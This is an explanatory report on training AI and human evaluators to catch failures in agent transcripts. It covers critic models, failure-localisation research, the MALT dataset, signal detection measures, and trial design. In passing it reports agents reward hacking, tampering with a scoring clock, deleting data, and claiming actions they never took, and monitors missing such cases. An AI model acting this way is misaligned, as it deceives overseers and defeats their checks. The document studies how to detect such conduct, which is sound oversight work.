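With retrieval, the operator keeps a library of diagnosed cases, and for each new transcript, a program adds the most similar cases to the evaluator's prompt. The trainer tunes how the search measures similarity and how many cases it fetches. The library can hold hundreds of failures, and adding another requires no training. But a search that compares wording would probably miss the link between the cancelled hotel bookings and the deleted database. Searching the analysts' one-sentence diagnoses might work better, but a model would first have to draft a diagnosis of the new transcript. The program will also return cases when nothing in the library is relevant, and these can mislead the evaluator.

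Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The trainer supplies traces labelled with whether each run failed and, often, which step was wrong. A program then adjusts the weights so that the model's verdicts match the labels more often. Training can use thousands of cases, but the model learns whatever separates the labelled failures from the rest, which may include incidental differences in formatting and the labellers' mistakes.

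### The critic experiment

Recorded failures are scarce, so it matters whether made-up ones can replace them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested this at OpenAI with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on problems in code written by ChatGPT. They trained it as follows:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one as if they had found it in a code review. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.
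2. The contractors ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing where the bug was.
3. A separate model learned to predict these rankings.
4. The training program adjusted CriticGPT to write critiques that this model would rank highly.

When CriticGPT was in use, a search program generated 28 candidate critiques and picked one, giving a bonus for each extra comment. With a larger bonus, the critic caught more bugs but also made more false claims.

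One test used inserted bugs that the researchers had kept out of training. The other used natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced itself and an earlier reviewer had noticed. Contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python wrote critiques for comparison, typically spending about 50 minutes on each. Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them:

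| Bugs | Comparison | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted | Models' critiques and contractors' critiques | More than 80% |
| Natural | CriticGPT and contractors | 62.8% |
| Natural | Contractors helped by CriticGPT and contractors alone | 60.4% |
| Natural | CriticGPT and ChatGPT | 62.7% |

The paper gives 69% confidence intervals for the natural bugs. The usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide, but all three would still exclude 50%.

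These percentages measure preference, not the share of inserted bugs caught. The models also caught substantially more of those bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the programming libraries.

But CriticGPT's critiques contained many more invented bugs and nitpicks than the contractors' own, and ChatGPT's contained the most. The paper shows these rates only in charts and describes CriticGPT's rate as still quite high.

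Contractors who worked with CriticGPT started from its comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Their critiques were more complete than those of contractors working alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's but with fewer invented problems. They often deleted comments but added new ones less often, so they seem to have contributed mostly by removing false alarms. An operator who has people check only what a model flags should probably expect them to contribute in the same way.

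The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers that a first reviewer had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without a critique, second reviewers downgraded only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. CriticGPT therefore found failures that people had missed, although convincing critiques may have persuaded some reviewers.

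In a harder test, critics gave no significant help. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition problem worked, and couldn't run the code.

### Inserted and natural errors

GPT-4 is several generations old, but the comparison between inserted and natural bugs is still useful. In automated tests, critics trained only on unaltered answers did much worse on both kinds of bug. McAleese and colleagues suspect this happened because raters agreed less about critiques when nobody had told them where the bug was.

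The benefit of inserted bugs probably came from raters knowing what the bug was. The unaltered answers had no known bug, and many had no serious bug at all. A recorded failure whose deciding step has been diagnosed would give raters the same kind of reference as an inserted bug. The result therefore doesn't show that made-up failures are better than recorded ones, but it is a good reason to diagnose recorded failures carefully before using them for training.

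CriticGPT also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Without the search program, it could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs, although ChatGPT had more training. What CriticGPT learned from inserted bugs still partly carried over to natural ones, since it found more natural bugs and made fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

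The drop from more than 80% to 62.8% doesn't measure those gaps, because the natural bugs were easier for people to find, which left CriticGPT less room to improve on the contractors' work. A reviewer had already noticed all of these bugs, so the test also couldn't measure how well CriticGPT finds natural bugs that people overlook.

### Training on agents' traces

CriticGPT read short pieces of code, but an agent's trace may run to hundreds of steps. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 runs by agents doing software engineering, computer tasks and scientific data analysis. The tasks came from benchmarks rather than customers, but the agents made the mistakes themselves.

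Six large models first judged the runs. The best found the exact step of the first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed computer runs. Deciding whether a run had failed was easier, but the models made very different trade-offs between catching failures and raising false alarms. In the software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of failures and wrongly flagged about 55% of successful runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 32% of failures and wrongly flagged about 17% of successful runs. (The false-alarm rates are derived from the paper's precision figures.) Newer models may do better.

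Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a much smaller model with 4 billion weights, on 1,904 software and computer runs in which people had labelled every step. Gemini 3 Flash saw the labels and wrote an explanation for each verdict, and Scout learned to imitate these explanations. Next, Scout wrote its own analyses, and the training program rewarded the accurate ones. For a failed run, the reward was

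reward = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × V

where R_c is the share of sound steps that Scout passed, R_i is the share of wrong steps that it flagged, and V is 1 if it correctly said that the run had failed and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that 3 of a run's 30 steps are wrong. A model that passes every step gets 0 under the formula, whereas averaging R_c and R_i would give it (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. A model that flags 2 of the 3 wrong steps and passes 24 of the 27 sound ones gets 0.7 × 0.89 × 0.67 + 0.3, or about 0.71. Because the formula multiplies the two shares, a model can't do well by flagging every step or none. For a sound run, the model gets the 0.7 only if it passes every step.

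Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located first mistakes better than the large models, and that this ability carried over to the scientific runs, which were not in its training data. That test included only 38 short failed runs, averaging about ten steps. People supplied the correct answers, so the study can't show whether Scout does better than people. The preprint still has placeholders where some results should be.

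Scout could also pick the best of several attempts by an agent. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 computer tasks, this raised the agent's success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%. The best of the larger models raised it to 84.3%, about five fewer tasks than Scout. On the scientific tasks, Scout's picks raised the result from 50.1% for a single attempt to 53.2%.

Labelling every step by hand takes a lot of work, so other researchers have automated it. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a model to find the deciding step, using more than 2,000 failures from six systems of cooperating agents. Some came from inserting faults into successful runs, as in Who&When Pro. For runs that had failed naturally, a program tried a small correction at each step to find which step decided the outcome. This method is similar to the replay test for the refund case, and it should help with natural failures because it starts from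 them.

Other methods need no step labels and use data that operators have plenty of. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) uses only successful runs for training, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* uses failed runs that nobody has diagnosed.

### New systems and new log formats

An operator will eventually change the software that runs its agents, and an evaluator trained on the old logs may not cope with the new ones. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, tested this with a simple program rather than a language model. It represents each step by its words and short strings of characters, and learns which of these distinguish the deciding step from the other steps in the same trace. The table gives how often it found the exact step, along with the score for always choosing the last step:

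| Failures in the test | RecordRoute | Always the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted, from familiar agent software | 90.9% | 49.4% |
| Inserted, from unfamiliar sets of tasks | 82.0% | 49.4% |
| Inserted, from unfamiliar agent software | 49.0% | 49.4% |
| Natural | 27.1% | 2.3% |

RecordRoute scored moderately lower on new tasks, but with new agent software it did no better overall than always choosing the last step. More than half of the traces came from one software framework, SmolAgents. RecordRoute found 92.6% of the deciding steps in those traces when its training data included other SmolAgents traces, and 30.8% when it didn't. Leaving them out also removed about half of the training data, so the unfamiliar format may not explain the whole drop. If each of the eight frameworks counts equally, RecordRoute scored 55.0% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 29.1% for always choosing the last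 step, so some of what it learned transferred.

Duan and colleagues also replaced the content words and numbers in the traces but kept the punctuation, word lengths, headings and common function words. The program still found the deciding step 86.8% of the time, which further suggests that it relied more on how the step looked than on what the agent did.

The last column of the table also shows a weakness of inserted failures. In these data, about half of the inserted errors were in the last step, but only 2.3% of the natural ones were. A model trained on the inserted errors could learn to look for errors in the last step too often.

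RecordRoute's score on natural failures comes from separate training on 218 of them, with different traces used for training and testing. These traces averaged 27 steps, compared with 6 for the inserted failures, which also made the test harder. RecordRoute found 59 of the 218 deciding steps, a small gain over the 52 found by Qwen2.5-14B, an older language model that was not trained on them.

A trainer can convert all traces to one layout so that the model depends less on format. Rahman and colleagues turned every step into a thought, an action and a result. Duan and colleagues removed the headers that identified the agent and the step. It might also help to train on several versions of each trace, with different tool names and layouts, so that they share only the failure.

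### Wrong labels and the MALT dataset

Labels can be wrong even when people have reviewed the traces. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, but consistent ones can teach the model to miss certain failures. If reviewers always pass forbidden deletions that happened to do no harm, the model will learn to pass them too. Scout's training method could make this worse, because Gemini would write a plausible explanation for a wrong label as readily as for a right one.

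Operators would be mistaken to label every completed task as sound. In a safety audit, Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, some of them in runs that the benchmark scored as solved. In one case, an agent deleted the packages installed on its machine. A keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions. About 43% of the failed runs had no single deciding step to label.

METR (2025) ran into the label problem when it built MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. METR made it to test model evaluators rather than to train them. It includes 103 natural examples of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by breaking the rules of its task. There are even fewer natural examples of other misbehaviour, so METR added 1,505 runs, in most of which it had instructed a model to misbehave. Human reviewers judged another 1,014 runs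 sound, and 8,229 more are presumed sound.

METR estimates that 6% of the runs presumed sound, about 490, are mislabelled. If most of these contain misbehaviour, they outnumber the natural examples of reward hacking several times over, and training a model on the whole collection would teach it to accept these failures as sound. METR used only human-reviewed runs for its own tests.

In those tests, the best evaluator detected 87% of reward hacking at a false-alarm rate of 5%. METR had only prompted the evaluators, not trained them for the task. They missed some glaring cases, including one in which an agent altered the clock that the scoring program used, to make its own code appear a thousand times faster. OpenAI's o4-mini gave this run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers. METR also warns that many of the instructed examples are obvious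 and that the natural ones lack variety, so a good score on MALT isn't enough to show that an evaluator will work in practice.

### When test failures leak into training

A test overstates an evaluator's skill if some of the held-out failures have leaked into the training data. Suppose that a model catches 50% of new failures and 95% of those in its training data. If 30 of the 100 failures in a test were in the training data, the model's expected score is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 50% = 63.5%. The operator would then expect it to catch nearly two-thirds of new failures, when it catches half. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) lists this kind of contamination among the faults that don't show up in the usual measurements.

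Leaks between training and test data are easy to overlook. Removing exact copies won't catch two reports that describe the same incident in different words. If several runs of one task are split between training and testing, the model may recognise the task. To prevent this, Duan and colleagues kept all traces with the same task on one side of the split. Untrained evaluators can have the same problem if the retrieval library contains a test case along with its verdict.

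If a transcript containing the solution to a private test leaks into the training data for the next generation of agents, those agents may pass because they have seen the answer. METR therefore released only the 7,179 MALT transcripts whose tasks were already public. Once a company has trained a model on a test, deleting the test from its files doesn't remove what the model has learned, so evaluators need new failures.

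### Turning past findings into checks

Some failures don't need a trained model to detect them. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a system in which experts write traps, scoring guidelines and audit rules once, and software then applies them to each new version of an agent. In tests with 23,500 agent turns, the system found agents that claimed to have saved a record but had never called the tool that saves it. Comparing the claim with the trace is enough to prove this. Bousetouane keeps such findings separate from the scores that models assign, which depend more on the choice of scoring model.

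The study tests software from Bousetouane's own company, and its rules come from experts' knowledge rather than logged failures. But an operator could use diagnosed failures to write similar rules, such as the rule against deciding a refund without the order record. A program can check that rule in every conversation with little compute, and will always give the same result for the same conversation.

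Detecting the database deletion would take a program to find every command that changes live data during a freeze, and a model or a person to judge whether "we'll need to fix that" counted as permission. Even the simple refund rule needs maintenance. If the operator renames the lookup tool, the program may flag every refund decision or none, depending on how the rule is written. The operator should rerun each check on the original failure and its contrast case after every such change.

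## Testing whether training improved detection

A course that only makes evaluators more suspicious raises both their hit rate and their false-alarm rate. Catching more failures after the course therefore doesn't prove that evaluators have learned to recognise them, and a useful test has to distinguish better judgment from greater suspicion.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, provides two measures. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is how well an evaluator tells failures from sound cases. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the evaluator requires before flagging a case.

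d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If d′ is 0, the evaluator flags sound cases at the same rate as failures. A positive c means the evaluator is reluctant to flag cases, and a negative c means the evaluator tends to flag them.

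Suppose that an evaluator reads 1,000 traces, 10 of which contain a failure, before a course and a similar set afterwards:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% (5 of 10) | 80% (8 of 10) |
| False-alarm rate | 5% (about 50 of 990) | 15% (about 149 of 990) |
| d′ | 1.64 | 1.88 |
| c | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 9% | about 5% |

The evaluator's judgment improved slightly, but most of the extra hits come from the lower criterion. If d′ had stayed at 1.64, an evaluator who flagged 15% of the sound traces would have caught about 73% of the failures. The new d′ would have given a hit rate of only 59% at the old false-alarm rate of 5%.

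With a lower criterion, the evaluator catches three more failures but raises 99 more false alarms, or 33 for each extra failure caught. That may be a good trade if a missed failure could destroy a customer's data. But the operator could probably have achieved most of this by asking evaluators to flag more, so a course has to raise d′ to be worth more than that request.

The formulas break down when someone catches every failure, because z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, avoids this by calculating the hit rate as (hits + 0.5)/(cases + 1) and the false-alarm rate in the same way. An evaluator who catches all 10 failures then gets a hit rate of 95%, and one who catches all 20 in a longer test gets 98%. These rates give different values of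 d′, so the tests before and after a course should be the same length.

The two tests should also use traces of similar length. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies d′ and c to language models that review another system's recommendations, and describes two ways a more elaborate trace could affect these measures. Convincing detail could make errors harder to catch, which would lower d′. Or each extra step could give the reviewer something more to doubt, which would lower c and cause false alarms on correct work. If the second test had longer traces than the first, a trainer could mistake either effect for a result of the course.

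### Why people miss rare failures

Even good evaluators may do worse in real work than in a test, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, demonstrated this with volunteers who searched simulated luggage. Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013), in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*, give the figures:

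| Images with a target | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

After many bags without a target, people stop searching each bag sooner and seem to require more evidence before they report a target. In later experiments, making targets rare mainly raised this criterion and left sensitivity about the same.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained screeners also miss rare targets. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that breast screening readers missed 30% of the cancers during clinical work but 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common among the cases they read.

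How often each type of target appears also affects detection. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An evaluator who sees wrong refunds every day might overlook an unauthorised deletion that happens once a year.

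If the luggage figures applied to transcripts, an evaluator who missed 7% of failures in a test with equal numbers of failures and sound cases would miss 30% in a live queue where one transcript in a hundred contains a failure. Those exact numbers are unreliable here, because looking for an object in a picture is quite different from reading a log. Rarity could even lead evaluators to flag more of the ambiguous cases. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts missing rare targets with a tendency to widen the definition of a target as clear examples become scarce, and examines whether feedback explains the difference. An evaluator who widened the definition in this way would start to flag trivial faults when serious ones became rare.

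Inattention may be part of the problem. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Teaching evaluators more about failures wouldn't fix that, but shorter sessions might.

### Inserting known failures into real work

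Many airports use threat image projection because real threats are rare. As *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains, software adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners then see threats more often and get feedback on their performance, which real threats are too rare to provide. According to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

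Some evidence suggests that seeing more threats helps baggage screeners detect them afterwards. In the 2013 study, screeners checked five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many threats. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that they found a higher proportion of the threats in that set, and that the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were rare again.

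Other remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and others tried in 2007, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, but they also raised false alarms.

Becker and colleagues got a better result with simpler images. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. The students received no feedback on the real trials, one in ten of which contained a T. In one block, the experimenters added 50 trials with feedback, either spread throughout the block or grouped in the middle. Both arrangements increased hits on the real trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

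A second experiment, with 160 students, had two targets, T and O. When all the inserted trials contained the same letter, the students found that letter more often in the real trials but did no better on the other. A third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 students, with one letter making up 80% of the inserted targets. Their hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. They inspected about as many items as before, but looked first at those that resembled the frequent target. A fourth experiment suggested that the insertions worked by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone.

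Becker and colleagues conclude that the insertions improved discrimination and did not shift the students' criterion for reporting a target. But with so few false alarms, a shift would be hard to detect. If students in the third experiment had wrongly reported a target in 0.5% of the displays without one, a rise to 0.9%, or about one more false alarm for every two students, would have been enough to explain the extra hits with no change in d′.

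An operator could copy the method by adding recorded failures to an evaluator's queue and revealing each one after the verdict. If a day's 100 transcripts contain one real failure, 10 inserted ones would raise the share of failures from 1% to 10%. The second experiment suggests varying the kinds of failure, because evaluators may get no better at finding any kind the operator leaves out. The inserted transcripts also have to look genuine. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, doubts that projected images look real enough to change how common threats seem to screeners, and a shortened trace in a queue of full logs would stand out even more.

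An alternative is to have a second person read each transcript. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Becker and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether a second reader reduces the effect of rarity, and warn that adding one may cost too much.

### Training sets full of failures

To test whether training only on failures prepares people to spot rare ones, Madhavan and colleagues had students look for unusual weapons, such as sharp pieces of glass, in X-ray images of luggage. Weapons appeared in 100%, 50% or 20% of the images during training, and in 20% during the test. The students had four seconds per image, received feedback, and weren't told how common weapons would be.

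When the test used the same weapons as the training, the three groups (36 students in total) did not differ significantly in sensitivity or false alarms. Another 33 students were tested on weapons that had not appeared in their training. Among them, the group that had trained only on images with weapons had a hit rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 42%, while the group that had seen weapons in 20% of its training images had rates of 48% and 17%. (One of the paper's tables has 2% instead of 17%, but the reported d′ fits 17%.) A trainer who tested people only on the failures they had studied could therefore miss the extra false alarms.

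In that experiment, the first group had also seen five times as many weapons. A third experiment, with 34 students, showed every group 100 weapons in training and again tested them on new ones:

| Training images with a weapon | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 33% | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| 50% | 59% | 20% | 1.06 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 61% | 16% | 1.27 | 0.36 |

The values of c are calculated from the average rates in the table. The 100% group, who never saw a harmless bag in training, raised about twice as many false alarms as the 20% group (p = 0.036) and had a significantly lower criterion. They were not measurably better at telling weapons from other objects, as the differences in hit rate and d′ could easily be due to chance. However, the 20% group had five times as much practice.

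A course could start with equal numbers of failures and sound contrast cases, so that trainees get enough practice with both, and then make failures rarer. Lessons about normal conduct may also help. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* describes a course that taught novices to recognise 14 categories of harmless item and no threats, and reports better sensitivity. Evaluators could similarly study how an agent properly retries a failed lookup or asks before deleting something.

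### Direct evidence

A search on December 4, 2026 of the main preprint archive for AI research, limited to papers since June 2025, found no trial that trained professional AI evaluators or red teams and measured what they caught afterwards. Such a trial may exist, since this was a single search that did not include news reports or company websites.

Ordinary red-team exercises can't show whether training improved detection. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that they don't randomly assign people to different conditions, so they can't show what caused a difference in performance. The trials the paper covers do assign people at random, but they measure the effect of access to an AI, not of training.

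Finding enough participants may be difficult but not impossible. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists past exercises by size, and at least one involved 1,000 or more red teamers.

### A trial for evaluators

A trial would randomly assign evaluators to two main groups. One would study recorded failures and contrast cases. The other would spend the same time on general method, such as how to reconstruct a timeline, check permissions and verify an agent's claims, without seeing any recorded failures. The second group needs a course too, because otherwise any difference between the groups might come from spending a day thinking about transcripts. A small third group would only be asked to flag more, to show how much results change when evaluators lower their threshold for flagging.

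Everyone would take a test before and after. The second test would contain held-out failures of several kinds:

| Held-out failures | What better detection would suggest |
|---|---|
| Same system and cause, later date | The course helps with repeats |
| Other system, same cause | Trainees recognise the cause in unfamiliar logs |
| Same system, other cause | Trainees have become better at reading this system's logs |
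| Other system and cause | The training transfers broadly |

The failures used in the test should all date from after the course material was finished. This keeps test cases out of the training and shows whether the lessons still apply after the model has changed. The test also needs failure-free cases from the same systems and dates, so that trainees can't guess the answer from a log's format. Two readers who don't know which group each participant is in should agree on the correct answers before the test.

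The test should also include failures found through complaints or random reading, not only those found through monitoring alerts. Bajaj classified 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, meaning that existing measures had not revealed the failure. The sample is small, and the work comes from a single independent researcher, so the exact share is uncertain.

A test with a realistic share of failures could be too long. If 1% of the transcripts contained a failure, each person would have to read 2,000 to encounter 20. A test with 20 failures and 80 sound cases is manageable but will probably overstate the share of failures people catch in real work. The trainer could instead hide the test cases among several weeks of ordinary transcripts, with the evaluators' consent.

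Everyone should take another test about three months later, since the experiments with missed alarms covered at most a week. This test needs new cases of similar difficulty. One way is to prepare two sets and have half of each group take set A first and the other half take set B first.

### How many people the trial needs

Suppose that the group trained on general method catches 50% of the held-out failures and the trainer wants to be able to detect a rise to 65%. The usual formula for comparing two percentages is

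n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of independent judgments per group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates. The 1.96 corresponds to two-sided significance at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is

n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.0225 ≈ 167

One person's judgments aren't independent, because a careful reader will do well on most of them. To correct for this, the trainer multiplies n, the number of independent judgments each group needs, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between them. If each person judges 20 failures and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 2.9. Each group then needs about 484 judgments, which takes 25 people instead of the nine needed without the correction. If a fifth of participants are likely to miss the delayed test,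 the trainer should recruit 32 per group.

Giving each person more cases helps only a little. With 100 failures each, the trial would still need 19 people per group. A higher correlation matters much more. At ρ = 0.3, the trial would need 56 people with 20 failures each.

These numbers are for hits alone. To detect a rise in false alarms from 5% to 10%, the trial needs about 432 independent judgments per group. With 80 sound cases per person and the same correlation of 0.1, that requires 49 people per group. A trial with 25 people per group could therefore show that a course raised the hit rate without detecting that it had also doubled false alarms.

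The calculation also treats the failures as interchangeable. If everyone judges the same 20 failures, the result may depend on peculiarities of that set, so drawing each person's cases from a larger pool is better. Testing each kind of held-out failure separately would take about 20 of each kind per person.

A pilot can show whether 50% is a realistic starting point. Xu and colleagues tested untrained online participants, whose average accuracy was 78% on one set of questions about deception and 44% on another. If evaluators already catch nearly every failure in the pilot, the test can't show much improvement.

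### Measuring red teams

Red teams have no fixed list of failures to find, so d′ and c don't apply. A practical measure is the number of distinct new failures a team finds per hour of testing. Reviewers count failures with the same cause once, however many ways the team provokes them, and count a failure as new only if its cause appears in neither the course nor the operator's records. Majumdar and colleagues note that the field has no agreed criteria for assessing red teams, so the trainer should write these definitions down before testing begins.

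The groups need to test the same system, with the same number of testers and for the same number of hours, because new failures get harder to find as testing continues. They also need identical instructions. If only the trained group is told to "find something nobody has seen", that instruction could explain the result. Majumdar and colleagues report that many red teamers know little about fields such as law or linguistics, so a trainer with few participants should divide the specialists evenly between the groups before assigning everyone else at random.

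Reviewers pool the reports from both groups, remove anything that reveals who wrote them, and try to reproduce each failure. They then sort the failures by cause. For example, two groups of ten might each test for six hours per person, or 60 hours in total:

| | Trained on past failures | Trained on general method |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed reports | 30 | 20 |
| Distinct causes | 9 | 11 |
| Distinct new failures | 3 | 6 |
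| New failures per hour | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The group that studied past failures wrote more reports than the other group but found half as many new failures. This could be a sign of fixation, but if the groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about half the time. Detecting a true difference of this size 80% of the time would take about 23 new failures in one group and 46 in the other. At these rates, that means roughly 460 hours of testing per group, and more if testers share ideas, because their discoveries would not be independent.
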